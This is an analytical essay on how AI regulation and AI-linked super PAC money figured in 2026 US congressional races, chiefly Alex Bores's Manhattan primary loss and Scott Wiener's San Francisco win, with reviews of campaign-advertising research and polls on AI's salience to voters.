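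The second part is much harder to defend. Bores rose from 9% to 35%, but Lasher rose from 8% in the same poll to 39% without any AI company's investors attacking him. Lasher had advantages that Bores lacked, above all Bloomberg's money and the support of Nadler and Hochul, so the comparison doesn't prove that Bores would have risen without the attack. But it does mean that Bores's rise alone isn't evidence for Calvin's explanation.

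Leading the Future did not celebrate when Bores lost, which Calvin also took as a sign that its leaders knew they weren't responsible. Asked for comment, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The group may also have been unenthusiastic about the winner, who had cosponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to stop the building of data centres.

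### What research says about advertising in primaries

Political scientists have good reasons to think advertising matters more in a primary than in a general election. Most general-election voters pick their own party's candidate regardless of the ads they see. In a primary, every candidate has the same party label, so voters have less information to guide their choice and are easier to persuade.

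*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left a comparable group alone. Its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. It did find signs of persuasion in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels give no guidance. But most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits rather than television.

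*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared places with more and less advertising between 2000 and 2018. It found much larger effects in races for lower offices than for president, probably because voters know less about the candidates. These were also general elections, but that reason applies even more strongly to two Assembly members whom most of Manhattan had never heard of.

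The effects of campaign advertising may not last. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues (2011) studied a campaign for governor of Texas that let them randomise when and how heavily about $2 million of advertising ran in different areas. Support for the candidate rose sharply but soon fell back. If Manhattan was similar, the January advertisement about ICE had little direct influence on people voting in June, and spending in the last two weeks mattered most. Bores's supporters probably outspent his attackers several times over in those weeks.

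*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007), a review of the research, found no reliable evidence that attacking an opponent wins votes, though people do tend to remember the attacks. One reason is that voters may turn against the attacker. A super PAC isn't on the ballot, so this backlash would hurt it less than it would hurt a rival candidate. But *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) found in an experiment that people may discount a group's attack when they learn about the financial interests behind it. Bores spent months telling voters about the financial interests behind Think Big.

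In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023) ran an experiment during an Italian mayoral election with three main candidates. When one candidate attacked another, the third, who had stayed out of it, benefited most. The Manhattan race partly fits this pattern. Lasher attacked Bores's backers in debates, but he could let two networks of AI donors fight over Bores while he talked about housing, affordability and reviving the Democratic Party.

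None of this research gives a figure that applies to Bores. It suggests that $8 million of attacks plausibly lost him votes, and that $19 million of support just as plausibly won him some. The possible effects are large compared with the four-point margin.

### Why the numbers can't separate the effects

Asking whether the attack hurt Bores can mean asking how Think Big's advertisements affected the people who saw them, or how he would have done if Leading the Future had never targeted him. The advertisements could have cost him votes even if the decision to run them helped him overall, because that decision also led to the news coverage and much of the money spent supporting him.

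A small effect would have been enough to change the result. If Think Big's $8 million in advertisements moved one voter from Bores to Lasher for every $3,700 spent, they would account for the whole margin. In April, Neyman estimated that a vote in this race cost about $700. Even if the true cost was five times that, the advertisements alone could have been decisive. By the same arithmetic, the spending in support of Bores gained him more votes than the attack lost him, and he would not have had most of that gain without the attack. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that voters stopped noticing the advertisements after several mailers.

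To isolate the effect of the advertisements, a researcher would need to compare similar voters who differed only in whether they saw them. The Manhattan district offered no such comparison, because everyone lived in the same television market and could read the same news. The attack, the news coverage, the money supporting Bores and Bloomberg's spending all grew in the same few months, as endorsements were arriving and people were starting to pay attention. An experiment that showed the advertisements to randomly chosen voters could have measured their immediate effect. Either side may have run one privately, as campaigns often do, but no results are public.

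The age gap in the polls has several possible explanations. In the survey for AARP, Lasher led Bores by 11 points among voters aged 50 and over, although he won by only four points overall. Older people watch more television, so Think Big's attacks might have caused the gap. But older voters would also have seen the ads supporting Bores, and they are the most likely to remember Bloomberg as mayor and to care whom Nadler wanted as his successor.

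On balance, the evidence suggests that being targeted helped Bores, at least until the spring. Before the attack, he was one of several little-known local politicians in a race with a Kennedy, and he had no realistic prospect of $19 million in outside help. It is much less clear that the attack brought him closer to winning than he would have come in a quieter race. Bloomberg might have spent less on Lasher if Bores had looked weaker, and Lasher and Schlossberg would have had no AI super PACs to complain about. Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20% to 30% between October and April, and attributed the increase partly to the attack. That seems a reasonable guess at the size of the benefit, but it is a forecaster's judgement.

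### A winner who had backed the same bill

Lasher also supported AI regulation, so his victory was not a vote against it. He was the second sponsor listed on the RAISE Act, and he was stricter than Bores on data centres. According to Rogelberg, he later promised the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

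The line treated OpenAI and Anthropic as equivalent, though OpenAI's president had helped pay to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and people at Anthropic had helped pay to defend him. It was still good politics, because Lasher could say he was independent of the whole industry. Bores could no longer say that as easily after benefiting from money from the industry's employees. Because Lasher had cosponsored the bill but not written it, he shared the credit for a popular law without attracting the attack or the awkward support that Bores did.

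Supporters of AI safety could therefore describe even defeat as a kind of success. On election day, a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic that the race had come down to the RAISE Act's author and one of its cosponsors, which proved that Leading the Future's plan had "backfired". About a week earlier, Brad Carson, who runs the Public First network, had told Newsday "We win either way" and said that Lasher was also very good on AI.

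If Carson believed that, it is odd that his network spent about $13 million on the choice between them. The spending makes more sense if the network wanted to protect bill authors in particular, or to elect a champion who would make AI his main subject in Congress. By that measure, it failed. Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion", but couldn't. He rated Leading the Future no better, since the winner also favoured regulation. NOTUS, however, counted the result as one of the industry side's first victories in a competitive race.

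In a statement on election night, Bores said his opponents had set out to make people afraid to stand up to them and had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back". He won more than a third of the vote in a field of eight, in his first run for Congress. He lost to Lasher, who held the same position on the RAISE Act, Bores's best-known law, so voters could choose Lasher without opposing it.

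## What did authorship do for Wiener in San Francisco?

Wiener's AI laws probably won him few votes directly, but they attracted $3.5 million to a super PAC that supported him and gave him an answer to opponents who called him the technology industry's candidate. He led the June primary by 11 points and led Connie Chan by the same margin when she conceded in November. His fifteen years in elected office, wealthy local donors and large financial advantage over Chan explain his win better than SB 53 does.

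### The June primary

Mission Local wrote after the primary that the large crowd at Saikat Chakrabarti's campaign launch in October 2025 "spooked" Wiener into running before Pelosi had announced her retirement. Chakrabarti had made a fortune in technology and seemed able to copy Daniel Lurie, a political newcomer who had used his own wealth to become mayor of San Francisco less than a year earlier.

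Wiener had a long list of laws to run on. Twelve days before Wiener launched his campaign, Governor Newsom signed the senator's SB 79, which allows denser housing near public transport, a change Wiener had been trying to make since 2018. Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025) introduced him as the author of the state's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others, and listed AI policy among his credentials. His AI laws were recent additions to a record that most politically active San Franciscans already had opinions about.

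By late May Chakrabarti had put nearly $10 million into his own campaign, according to Mission Local (2026). Wiener had raised $3.9 million and was saving $1.3 million of it for the general election. Chan had raised $651,000 and had $72,000 left. Polls showed Wiener ahead, with Chan and Chakrabarti roughly tied for second place.

After months of silence on the race, Pelosi endorsed Chan on 18 May, two weeks before the vote. "I know the Congress, and I know Connie," she said, as quoted in ABC30's *State Sen. Scott Wiener advances to general election* (2026). KQED reported in 2024 that Pelosi objected to SB 1047, but there is no sign that the bill influenced her choice, and Chan also wanted to regulate AI.

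| | Primary, early count | Primary, later count | General election, 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | 41% | 40.7% | 55.5% |
| Chan | About 29% | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| Chakrabarti | Nearly 15% | 18% | – |
| Eight other candidates | About 15% | About 12% | – |

The early figures come from *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026). By 16 June, Wiener had 95,720 votes and Chan had 69,823, according to *California Election Results 2026* (2026), which copies the state's figures. Chakrabarti gained from the ballots counted last but finished a distant third. He had spent at least $8.8 million, or more than $200 for each of his roughly 42,000 votes. He then gave Chan his endorsement, his canvassers and some of his money.

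### Why Chan didn't catch up

Chan conceded on Wednesday 4 November, the day after the election, when she was trailing by 44.5% to 55.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). California counts postal ballots for weeks, so the certified result may differ a little.

Chan and Wiener had each gained 14.8 points since June. That was a small gain for Chan, because the candidate who had just endorsed her had won 18% in the primary. If she had kept her own supporters and added all of his, she would have had almost 48%. The other eliminated candidates included two Republicans and Marie Hurabiell, a former Trump appointee who had become a Democrat. Their voters were more likely to prefer Wiener, the more moderate finalist, but even if he had won all of them, he would have reached only about 52%.

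So if the same people voted in both elections, Wiener must have won over some of Chakrabarti's supporters. Chakrabarti had spent the spring accusing Wiener of gutting SB 53 for the AI lobby. The comparison is rough, since more people usually vote in November than in June, but it suggests that some of the voters most likely to have heard the accusation voted for Wiener anyway.

Pelosi's support also brought Chan less money than her allies might have hoped. Pelosi is among the most successful fundraisers in American politics, but an event she held for Chan on 7 July raised only about $100,000. GrowSF, a local group closer to Wiener's politics than to Chan's, gives that figure in *Pelosi Can't Lift Chan* (2026) and credits it to The San Francisco Standard. At the end of June, Chan had $362,000 in the bank and Wiener had nearly $1.3 million. Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September,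 but he remained $3 million ahead overall, according to Gilman and Zhou (2026), in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*.

### Abundant Future and the $3.5 million

The AI money in this race went through Abundant Future, a super PAC whose donors have long funded moderate politics in San Francisco. They included Garry Tan of Y Combinator, the venture capitalists Michael Moritz and Jeremy Liew, and Jeremy Stoppelman, who runs Yelp. Chris Larsen of Ripple, who also financed one of the groups defending Bores, gave $100,000. That was the largest individual donation by May, according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026).

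Public First Action had given five times as much. The filings that Mission Local examined in May list $500,000 from it and $250,000 from a criminal justice reform group. On 13 October, Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, relayed a Punchbowl News report that Public First Action had put in "another $3 million". The two sums add up to the $3.5 million in Transformer's tracker of AI campaign money, so they are probably all the group has given Abundant Future.

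Transformer treats the $3.5 million as indirect and excludes it from its California total of $2.01 million, which covers three other House races. Anyone who reads only that total would miss the largest AI-linked contribution in the state. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, wrongly says that Wiener's own campaign got the money. No House campaign could lawfully accept a contribution of that size. The money also didn't come from Anthropic, if Public First Action kept to the restriction on the company's gifts. Most of the donors are unknown.

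The first $500,000 helped fund Abundant Future, whose main public activity that spring was attacking Chakrabarti. By mid-May it had spent $764,000 against him, out of $778,000 spent by all outside groups. Its ads and mailers portrayed him as an outsider with few ties to the city. Chakrabarti wanted to require AI companies to get a federal licence before training their models, which is stricter than anything in Wiener's platform. If Public First Action had simply wanted the toughest regulator in Congress, it would have had reason to stay neutral or even support him. It seems to have preferred a legislator who had already passed a law to one who had only promised stronger rules.

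| | By May | By the end of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's campaign | $3.9 million raised | $5.7 million raised by late October |
| Chan's campaign | $0.65 million raised | Less than half of Wiener's total |
| Chakrabarti's campaign | Nearly $10 million of his own money | Out of the race |
| Public First Action's gifts to Abundant Future | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| All spending behind Wiener | – | At least $18 million |
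| All spending behind Chan | – | $5 million |

The last two rows come from *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026). Public First Action's $3.5 million is about 19% of the $18 million behind Wiener, or slightly less if the true total was higher. If Wiener's campaign spent all of its $5.7 million, outside groups spent about $12 million, and Public First Action supplied more than a quarter of that. Both shares assume that Abundant Future spent everything it received on this race.

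Even without the $3.5 million, Wiener's side would have had about $14.5 million, nearly three times as much as Chan's. The AI money added to an advantage he already had, and most of it arrived after California had begun mailing ballots. It might have mattered more if the race had tightened in the last two weeks, as some of his opponents thought it had.

Larsen supported both bill authors, but his donations show that he saw their needs differently. He gave $3.5 million to the group defending Bores, 35 times what he had given Abundant Future by May. He says he supports candidates who promote AI regulation, but in San Francisco he also had a more immediate interest. He and his company had put $10 million into one committee fighting a proposed tax on California's billionaires, which Wiener also opposed, so his gift to Abundant Future can't be counted as a reward for SB 53.

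### Why Leading the Future stayed out

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, appears to have spent nothing against Wiener. Transformer's tracker shows no money in his district from the super PACs it calls "pro-innovation". Elsewhere in California, those groups spent $599,280 supporting Representative Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and $400,130 supporting Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Leading the Future had named California as one of the first four states where it would work, and Wiener had written the country's best-known AI safety bill, but the network doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it stayed out of his race.

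His lead is the most convincing reason. Wiener was the favourite to finish first in June, and he would have advanced to November under the top-two system even if he had finished second. Stopping him would have required a long and expensive campaign with a good chance of a public defeat, which would have been unlikely to deter other legislators.

Voters' opinion of Wiener was also hard to change. Political advertising works best on voters who know little about a candidate, and few people in Manhattan knew much about Bores when the ads about Palantir began. But Wiener had represented San Franciscans since 2011, and they had re-elected him after hearing him called a tool of property developers, among other things.

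Wiener's rivals may have looked worse to the network. Chakrabarti wanted to license AI developers and turn struggling AI companies into public utilities. Chan supported a national moratorium on data centres and wanted cities to be free to regulate AI. This reason can't be enough on its own, because Bores's rival Lasher also wanted a data centre moratorium and the network still attacked Bores. But no candidate with a chance of winning in Manhattan proposed public ownership.

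Wiener's donors could have discouraged an attack too. Tan had been angry about one of Wiener's AI bills, according to The Intercept, but still gave $25,000 to Abundant Future. An attack would have put Leading the Future in conflict with prominent technology investors who liked Wiener for his work on housing. Leading the Future also supported the amended RAISE Act, which copies much of SB 53, so it probably didn't strongly object to SB 53, the law Wiener passed. It could still have objected to SB 1047, which was much tougher, and to his opposition to preemption.

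These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that writing a frontier AI bill makes a candidate a possible target, and that the network then picks one who looks beatable. Wiener never faced an attack like the one on Bores, so his victory doesn't show that an author can survive one.

### How much he campaigned on AI

Wiener's campaign did present the laws as proof of his independence. Its *AI That Benefits Everyone* credits him with being the first in the country to show that a legislator could "take on Big Tech" and win broad AI safeguards. It proposes a federal regulator and would have Congress restore much of what SB 53 had lost in Sacramento. Independent reviewers would check whether developers met minimum safety standards, and fines would be "steep". If a company repeatedly and wilfully broke the rules, a court could order it to stop developing models until it complied.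 Bores's platform similarly proposed that Congress enact what he had given up in Albany.

The platform also exaggerates the legislature's support for SB 1047. It says the bill passed the California legislature 32 to 1, which can only be a Senate vote. KQED reported that the Assembly, the larger chamber, was much more divided and passed it 41 to 16. The difference matters because Wiener is campaigning as someone who can get AI laws through Congress.

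Like Bores, Wiener tied AI to problems closer to voters' lives. He wanted larger unemployment benefits and Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan for everyone, in case AI eliminated large numbers of jobs. He told Mission Local (2026) that Europeans worry less about AI because they know they would keep their health care if they lost their jobs. He also wanted to tax AI developers and other companies that made exceptional profits by using AI, such as a drug company that used it to invent scores of new medicines.

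But other issues separated him from Chan more. Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026) introduced the November contest as a choice between opposing housing policies. Taxes were nearly as divisive. A state measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, mostly to fund health care. A San Francisco measure would have raised taxes on companies whose chief executive earned at least 100 times as much as their typical worker. Chan and Chakrabarti supported both, Pelosi supported the local one, and Wiener opposed both. In April, California's branch of the Service Employees International Union, one of the state's largest unions, withdrew its endorsement of Wiener because of his opposition.

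Wiener's AI bills helped him most as an argument against the charge that wealthy donors controlled him. The Intercept reported that he often answered this charge by listing the times he had taken on corporations, including with those bills. His housing laws couldn't serve the same purpose, because his critics regarded them as favours to developers. SB 1047 was a better example, since much of the industry had fought it and at least one of his own donors disliked it. His answer didn't settle the argument about taxes, on which he and his donors agreed.

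*Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reports that by autumn some voters were asking about AI and canvassers were learning how to answer them. This is modest evidence that people outside the industry care about the issue. But both candidates wanted regulation, so a voter who cared about AI could choose either.

After the election, Zhou and Gilman attributed Wiener's victory to experience, money and a head start. SB 53 contributed to the first two, but probably not by much, because he also had years of other legislation and at least $14.5 million from other sources. A senator with the same career and no AI laws would probably have won too, perhaps by a slightly smaller margin.

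### The attack on his backers

Wiener's opponents on the left saw Public First Action's money as confirmation of what they already believed. *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), from the progressive local news site 48 Hills, called him a "corporate Democrat" backed by the technology and property industries, and didn't distinguish donors who wanted AI regulation from those who wanted lower taxes. Three weeks before the vote, headlines about the $3 million gift from an "AI-funded group" revived the Chan campaign's charge that the industry had bought him.

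According to Newsroom America, Wiener replied that he had earned Public First's support by getting AI rules into law before any other American legislator. He was first with a frontier AI safety law, though other states had already regulated other uses of AI. His explanation of the group's motives is believable, given how much more it had spent on Bores, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a candidate shouldn't benefit from so much money from donors voters can't identify.

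The Phoenix Project, a group that tracks corporate money in the city's politics, thought the donors were hurting Wiener. *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, which the group published five days before the election, predicted a close result and suggested that San Franciscans' growing dislike of technology magnates was the reason. It cited a University of Southern California poll in which only 6% of California voters had a "very favorable" opinion of the major technology companies and a quarter had a "very unfavorable" one. The poll did not measure attitudes to candidates supported by those companies' investors. Wiener won by about 11 points, so any backlash was apparently too weak to make the race close, though he might have won by more with different donors.

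### The parody chatbot

In the summer, Wiener's campaign released the chatbot that parodied Chan. It ran on Anthropic's technology, so Chan's side could attack the chatbot's content and Anthropic at once.

The stronger objection was to how the chatbot portrayed Chan, which critics called racist and sexist. When she opened her new headquarters in the Mission district in August, a television crew asked her only about the chatbot, according to 48 Hills' *Wiener’s attacks on Chan backfire, badly* (2026). She replied that "mocking women and mocking the immigrant community is unacceptable". The chatbot had given her free airtime on a subject that drew sympathy, on a day when she might otherwise have struggled to get coverage.

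It is less clear that it "backfired, badly" in votes. 48 Hills strongly preferred Chan, and a hostile reception from reporters and activists doesn't show that undecided voters changed their minds. Chan's good fundraising quarter included August, which is consistent with a backlash, but by then she also had Pelosi's help and Chakrabarti's endorsement. Wiener's lead was as large in November as in June, so any lasting damage was probably small.

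The episode was especially awkward given Wiener's record. He had warned in his platform that AI-generated disinformation was distorting elections, and had called for disclosure rules for AI-generated political content. A parody labeled as one would satisfy such a rule, but it still encouraged voters to think of Wiener as a user of AI when he wanted them to think of him as the person who would control it.

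### A freshman with an AI record

Wiener will enter the House in January 2027 as part of a new Democratic majority, which Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, describes as apparently ready to regulate AI comprehensively. Few new members arrive with a national reputation on a subject their party wants to legislate on. Pho cautions that Wiener's record doesn't guarantee him power. Senior members usually control the committees that write bills, and a newcomer has to persuade them to use his ideas.

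Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats created one, Newsroom America reported. Party leaders choose the members of such committees, so expertise can count for more than years of service. He cited a proposal by Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, as a model for a strong federal regulator. He also wanted mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protection and a kill switch, similar to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. He still opposed broad federal preemption, arguing that states are useful places to try out laws.

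At an Axios event a month later, on 3 December, Wiener went much further. He called for "very strong action" in the new Congress's first 100 days, according to Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. He called it "the definition of loss of control" and wanted to block it at least until strong safeguards existed. He also proposed capping the computing power that companies use for research and training, which would leave more for consumer products and safety work.

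Fifteen months earlier Wiener had defended SB 53 as "very light touch". The new proposals would restrict what companies may build, which SB 53 did not do. The proposed cap on training would also restrict Anthropic, whose employees help fund the network that supported him. He proposed it after a report that many people read as evidence that Anthropic had already achieved recursive self-improvement. The proposal counts against the claim that the AI money had bought him, though a politician risks very little by giving a speech before taking office. It should also reassure donors who, like Neyman, had been less sure of Wiener's commitment to AI safety than of Bores's.

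Any of it will be very hard to pass. Wiener spent two years on frontier AI in Sacramento and had to give up most of SB 1047 to get a law, even though his own party held both chambers and the governor's office. A federal bill would also have to pass the Senate, and then President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Wiener said he was only "cautiously optimistic", citing Congress's poor record on regulating technology.

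## Do Democratic primary voters choose on AI regulation?

Few Democrats seem to choose a candidate mainly on AI regulation, although most voters want more of it. When pollsters asked voters in 2026 which one issue mattered most, between 1% and 3% named AI or data centres. Concern about AI grew before November, but it was mostly about data centres, electricity bills and jobs, which Bores's and Wiener's laws barely touch. Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Doug Fiefia in Utah, who also wrote state AI bills, won their races in 2026, but AI regulation doesn't clearly explain either victory.

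### Wanting a rule and voting on it

Polls have shown for more than a year that voters favor regulating AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a December 2025 poll, support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points. In March 2026, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Rogelberg.

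These polls measure opinion, or which side of an issue people take, but not salience, or how much the issue affects their vote. Suppose that 100,000 people vote in a primary between candidate A, who supports a rule requiring outside tests of AI models, and candidate B, who opposes it. Seventy percent of the voters support the rule, but only 3% of all voters, or 3,000 people, choose a candidate based on it. The other 97,000 split evenly.

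If those 3,000 voters support the rule at the same rate as everyone else, A gets 2,100 of their votes and B gets 900, so A wins by 1,200. But if 70% of them oppose the rule, perhaps because many work for technology companies, A loses by 1,200, even though 70,000 voters agree with A. If both candidates support the rule, the 3,000 have to choose on something else, such as which candidate wrote it.

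Manhattan was close to that last case, because Lasher had cosponsored Bores's bill. Three per cent of voters there is about 3,200 people. Bores needed 2,152 of Lasher's voters to switch to him, so a group of 3,200 could have elected him only if about two-thirds of them had voted for Lasher and been willing to switch.

### How high voters ranked AI

The best-known ranking, in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), placed AI 29th of 39 issues, but AI's importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Blue Rose tests messages for Democrats. Rogelberg reports a sample of more than 6,000 people.

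Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* described the firm's research very differently, reporting that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both descriptions can be right if those three issues ranked even lower than AI. A low-ranked issue can still matter in a primary. Most voters have priorities other than abortion, but enough Democrats care intensely about abortion rights that a candidate who opposed them would struggle in almost any Democratic primary.

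Most of the people who feel that strongly about frontier AI couldn't vote for Bores, and his donations came largely from other states. A committed minority spread across the country can fund a House campaign without supplying many votes in the district.

Other pollsters asked people to name a single priority. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) covers likely voters in competitive House districts. Napolitan News Service (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) let people answer in their own words. For the autumn, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports findings from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. The exit poll figures come from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the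 2026 elections* (2026).

| Poll | When and whom | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | By March 2026; more than 6,000 people | Importance of 39 issues | AI 29th, with the largest rise |
| Navigator Research | 5–14 May; 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | Most important issue for Congress to make a top priority | AI 1% |
| Napolitan News Service | 18–21 May; 2,000 registered voters | Most important issue, in their own words | Democrats' top three: economy 33%, Iran and foreign policy 21%, politics 14% |
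| Pew Research Center | 6–12 July; registered voters | The one issue they most wanted local House candidates to discuss, in their own words | Economic issues led |
| NBC News, in Reason | October; voters | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
| Exit polls, in CBS News | November election; voters | Whether data centres were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half |
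| Cygnal, in Mills | After the election; voters | What drove their vote | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |

The Napolitan figures are the most relevant to a primary because they report Democrats separately, and AI isn't among the Democrats' top three. But none of these polls isolates Democrats who vote in primaries, a smaller and more politically active group than all registered Democrats. The polls also don't measure what voters think of a candidate whom an AI super PAC supports or attacks.

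Questions that allow only one answer also hide many of voters' concerns. In Navigator's poll, housing received 1% too, although it was the main subject of the congressional race in San Francisco. Someone worried about rent can choose the cost of living, and someone afraid of losing a job to AI can choose the economy. A voter who disliked AI investors trying to buy a seat in Manhattan might well have chosen "government corruption", which got 15%.

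Congressional staff seem to see voters' priorities in much the same way. In an April survey of senior staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 93% named the cost of living. Democratic staff were only slightly more likely than Republican staff to choose AI (7% against 5%).

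### What changed by November

Public opinion turned against data centres quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, in which the public was evenly divided. In January 2026, 28% of Americans opposed having a data centre built within three miles of their home, and by October half did, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Supporting data centre construction slightly helped a candidate in January but had become a handicap by October.

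Salience rose too, though the size of the increase depends on the question. An issue can be a major factor for over half of voters but the main reason for only 1%, because voters can name several major factors but only one main reason. The exit poll question also mentioned data centres by name, which reminds people of a subject they might not have raised themselves. NBC's 3% is small, but Reason points out that practically nobody would have given that answer in 2024. Navigator's May poll and Cygnal's post-election poll both found 1%, which doesn't show growth in the share of people who put AI first, although the two firms asked different people different questions.

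Local ballot measures gave the clearest evidence of what voters wanted. Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. But a ballot measure covers only one issue, while a candidate for Congress takes positions on many, and many voters will accept a view on data centres they dislike to get the candidate's other positions.

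Most Republican voters told exit pollsters that they didn't want a data centre in their area, CBS News reports. They still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, although the party's members of Congress are much friendlier to data centres than Democratic members are. On other AI issues, including safety and regulation, the two parties' members hold similar positions on average, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

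Several journalists partly credited the backlash against AI for Democratic victories in November. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that it helped shape key races. PBS News (2026) reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Newsweek counted 13 strong supporters of AI among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published its analysis. That figure would be more informative if compared with the share of strong supporters among Republicans who held on in similar seats.

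An exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental group, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But Democrats had an advantage on almost every issue. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters cared most about the economy and strongly preferred Democrats on that too. Someone who has already decided to vote Democratic will usually tell a pollster that Democrats are better on data centres.

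However, *Reason* cites an analysis of campaign advertising that found Democrats who led their advertisements with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It also says that strategists in both parties had told the *New York Post* that the message was performing badly. *Reason*'s explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. It's also possible that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to try the message and would have done worse whatever they advertised.

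Candidates in a Democratic primary are even closer together on AI. After Bores lost, Democratic strategist Cooper Teboe told the technology news site The Information that AI was "now a litmus test" and that every candidate would have to explain how to stop it replacing people. He may be right, but the issue may not change many votes if all the serious candidates pass that test.

Data centres could instead explain the results for Bores and Wiener, who both opposed a moratorium on building them while their main opponents supported one. That would fit Lasher's win in Manhattan, but not Chan's loss in San Francisco by about 11 points in November, after the backlash against data centres had grown. Few people in either district had much reason to fear a large data centre being built nearby, so the issue may have mattered less there than in Ohio or Texas.

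### Jobs and bills before model safety

Voters who worried about AI mostly had concerns that a frontier AI bill doesn't address. Their main objection to data centres is higher electricity prices, according to Reason, which connects the issue to the cost of living. Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, as saying that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Mamo said they weren't angry about any one use of AI, and young union members in Michigan told him they feared for careers they had only just started.

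Blue Rose's surveys found the same concern about jobs. In March, 79% of 6,594 respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. When asked to choose, 58% preferred helping those workers, even if it limited technology companies' profits, and 20% preferred encouraging the companies to innovate. Among Kamala Harris voters, the split was 67% to 15%. The firm advised politicians that too many conversations about AI focus on policy details, timelines and regulation, and that "to voters, this is missing the point".

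Some of the answers depend heavily on the wording. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about AI's future development, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Mentioning AI also evidently makes people more anxious, since 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason, which includes losing one to AI.

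Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose also showed people more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos and measured how much each increased support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI increased it more than videos on other topics. This is the strongest evidence here that talking about AI can help a Democrat, because an experiment can separate the effect of a message from everything else in a campaign.

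Blue Rose's example script, however, warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. That is nothing like an advertisement for the RAISE Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that no credible research supports the 75% figure, and that Blue Rose was therefore measuring how well a false claim persuades people. Even if a more careful script worked as well, the result would apply to contests between Democrats and Republicans, not to primaries, where a rival Democrat can make the same promises.

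Blue Rose came closest to the concerns behind frontier AI bills when it asked about AI becoming more intelligent than humans, which 69% thought would be mostly harmful. ITIF called this a science-fiction hypothetical and thought the firm had given it too much prominence, but many of Bores's and Wiener's donors care about this possibility most. The result measures opinion, not how people vote. Bores's proposed AI dividend and Wiener's larger unemployment benefits probably addressed voters' concerns more directly than their laws did.

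### Manny Rutinel in Colorado

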